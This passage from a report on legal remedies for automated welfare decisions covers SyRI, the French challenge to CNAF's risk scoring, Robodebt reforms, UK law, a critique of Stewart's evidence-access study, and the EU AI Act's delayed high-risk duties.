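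Austria has had a similar dispute about a score that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. The data protection authority banned the score in 2020, and a court overturned the ban. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court applied the reasoning from SCHUFA and told the lower court to reconsider how strongly the score influenced job centre staff.

#### Britain's new rules

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

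A decision counts as automated only if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it, and ministers can define "meaningful" by regulation. The change matters less for benefits than for private companies, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed computers to make benefit decisions. DWP could argue that the new safeguards do not cover a refused advance, because an employee reviews the request. A claimant could cite SCHUFA to argue that the referral was itself a decision, but British courts need not follow that ruling because the EU court made it after Britain left.

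#### Does access to evidence decide cases?

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot test it. A person told that her risk score was 0.73 still doesn't know whether the agency used the right facts or would have scored a similar person differently. Stewart coded 168 disputes about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, challengers won 101 of 109 (93%) when they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and one of 11 when they obtained none. A better explanation from the organisation made no clear difference to whether they won.

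Thirty of the disputes are labelled "government benefits", but at least nine of these concern something else, such as visas, exam grades, child protection or the British Post Office's accounting software. Two other entries are doubtful. *Indiana v. IBM* was a contract dispute between a state and its supplier. Stewart records full access to evidence in a Dutch case about a system called SyRI, although the court noted that the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators.

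| Resolved "government benefits" disputes | Won with access to evidence | Won without access |
|---|---|---|
| As Stewart coded them | 20 of 20 | 1 of 3 |
| After removing the nine that are not about benefits | 12 of 12 | 1 of 3 |
| After also removing *Indiana v. IBM* and recoding SyRI | 10 of 10 | 2 of 4 |

The pattern remains after these corrections, but three or four cases without access are far too few to support a comparison. The wider dataset also has problems. One person did all the coding, and the case lists contain 13 defeats without access while the main results give 10. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair count as victories with full access, although public inquiries uncovered much of the evidence after the harm was done.

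Stewart accepts that the figures do not show that access helps people win. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win.

The study also proposes a remedy that would not require a lawsuit. Someone refused by an automated system would have 30 days to request access to a test version. She could then enter up to 50 altered versions of her case and see whether the result changed. Escher and Banovic used much the same method on Pennsylvania's website when they set a teenager's wages to zero. The method would suit a rule engine because a changed result would point to the rule behind it.

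For fraud models, Stewart would restrict testing to intermediaries such as licensed representatives and regulators, so that fraudsters could not use it to learn how to avoid detection. People's level of access would vary by field, but Stewart does not say which level would apply to public benefits.

### Halting a system

Courts have the clearest power to stop a system. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague used that power against SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch system that combined government records on matters such as tax, benefits, debts and housing to flag people in selected neighbourhoods who might be committing fraud. The court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

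The court accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud. But the state had kept the model secret to stop people adapting their behaviour to it, so the court could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The state also did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The claimants therefore won partly because they lacked the evidence that Stewart considers essential.

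The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the ruling did not automatically stop other risk models, and Rotterdam kept using its own until 2021.

#### The case against CNAF

The French claimants first asked CNAF to withdraw its scoring system. CNAF did not reply, which French law treats as a refusal. A brief published by ANAS, an association of social workers, asks the Conseil d'État to annul that refusal. The case, no. 498440, began in October 2024.

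La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced in January that ten more organisations had joined, bringing the total to 25, and that the French ombudsman had supported the discrimination claim. It expected a hearing in the spring. No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026, and CNAF is still using the new model.

Much of the case concerns CNAF's internal study, which compares households scoring in the top 5% with all households that receive benefits. According to the claimants' brief, lone parents, and especially women raising children alone, are over-represented in the top 5% under both the old and the new model. CNAF now says that the study is not reliable or significant. The top 5% is also a larger group than the one CNAF checks, since it used the score to select about 254,000 households for checks in 2021, or 1.9% of the total.

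The claimants think it very unlikely that the disparities would disappear among the households CNAF checks. That seems reasonable, but CNAF could settle the question by publishing the same figures for those households.

CNAF accepts that its scoring tends "by construction" to select poorer households, and points out that random checks would put pressure on different groups. It also says it needs family details to calculate benefits. The claimants answer that using a fact to select someone for inspection can harm her, even though using it to calculate her award does not.

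CNAF also replaced its model during the case. The claimants have therefore asked the court, if it rejects their main arguments, to order CNAF to end the scoring because they say the new version is unlawful. French judges can make such an order when circumstances change after the original decision. If they couldn't, an agency might escape a ruling by updating its software.

Stopping the score would not end disputed checks. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced another lawsuit, this one against arrangements that let police ask CNAF's local offices to check someone. The group says police trigger several thousand checks a year this way and need only suspect that a person is receiving benefits unlawfully to request one.

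#### Auditors and parliamentary committees

Public auditors and parliamentary committees can demand explanations, but they usually cannot order an agency to switch a system off. Britain's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. Public Law Project reports that DWP then promised to publish its fairness analyses, but told the committee it did not want to give further detail on how it would prevent unfair effects. The July 2025 assessment followed, so the committee's pressure helped outsiders see the disparities in the advances model, but DWP kept using it.

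The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six did not meet basic requirements. Its report put pressure on ministers, but the government still decided whether to repair or stop each system.

#### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. It wanted agencies to tell people when a decision is automated, give them a clear route to review, and open the business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also suggested that the government create or expand a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these proposals or agreed to them in principle, and began consulting on a framework in November 2024. No general law appears to have followed.

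Parliament has made some narrower changes. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old appeals tribunal in October 2024, and it must publish decisions that raise significant points of law or have major implications for government policy. The old tribunal's decisions against averaging under Robodebt were not published.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, including government agencies, must also disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make. Liam would have learned from such a notice that software had helped to calculate his debt, but the agency would not have had to explain that the software spread his wages over months when he had no job.

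### The EU AI Act and its delayed duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers parts of all four powers. It classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The supplier must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. An agency that builds its own system takes on these duties.

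Before first using such a system, a public agency must assess its likely effects on fundamental rights. The agency must assign trained staff to oversee the system. It must also keep the system's logs, register its use in an EU database and tell people that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them. Someone adversely affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. National authorities can order corrections or take a dangerous system out of use.

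Suppliers of benefit systems check their own compliance before launch and do not need an outside assessor. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Most benefit rule engines therefore fall outside it, including any that repeated Robodebt's averaging. Risk scores are harder to classify. An agency might argue that a model which only selects claims for checking does not assess eligibility. CNAF might also argue that its logistic regression is too simple to count as AI, because European Commission guidance excludes some uses of that method. A claimant could reply that CNAF's model learned its weights from past cases and helps the fund reclaim benefits.

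The Act has also banned some forms of "social scoring" since February 2025. The Commission's guidance gives the example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud from unrelated information, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. A fraud model that uses only relevant benefit records would probably be lawful under this rule.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them for benefit systems until 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use before the December 2027 date into line, unless the design of those systems changes significantly. An agency that introduces a risk model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.
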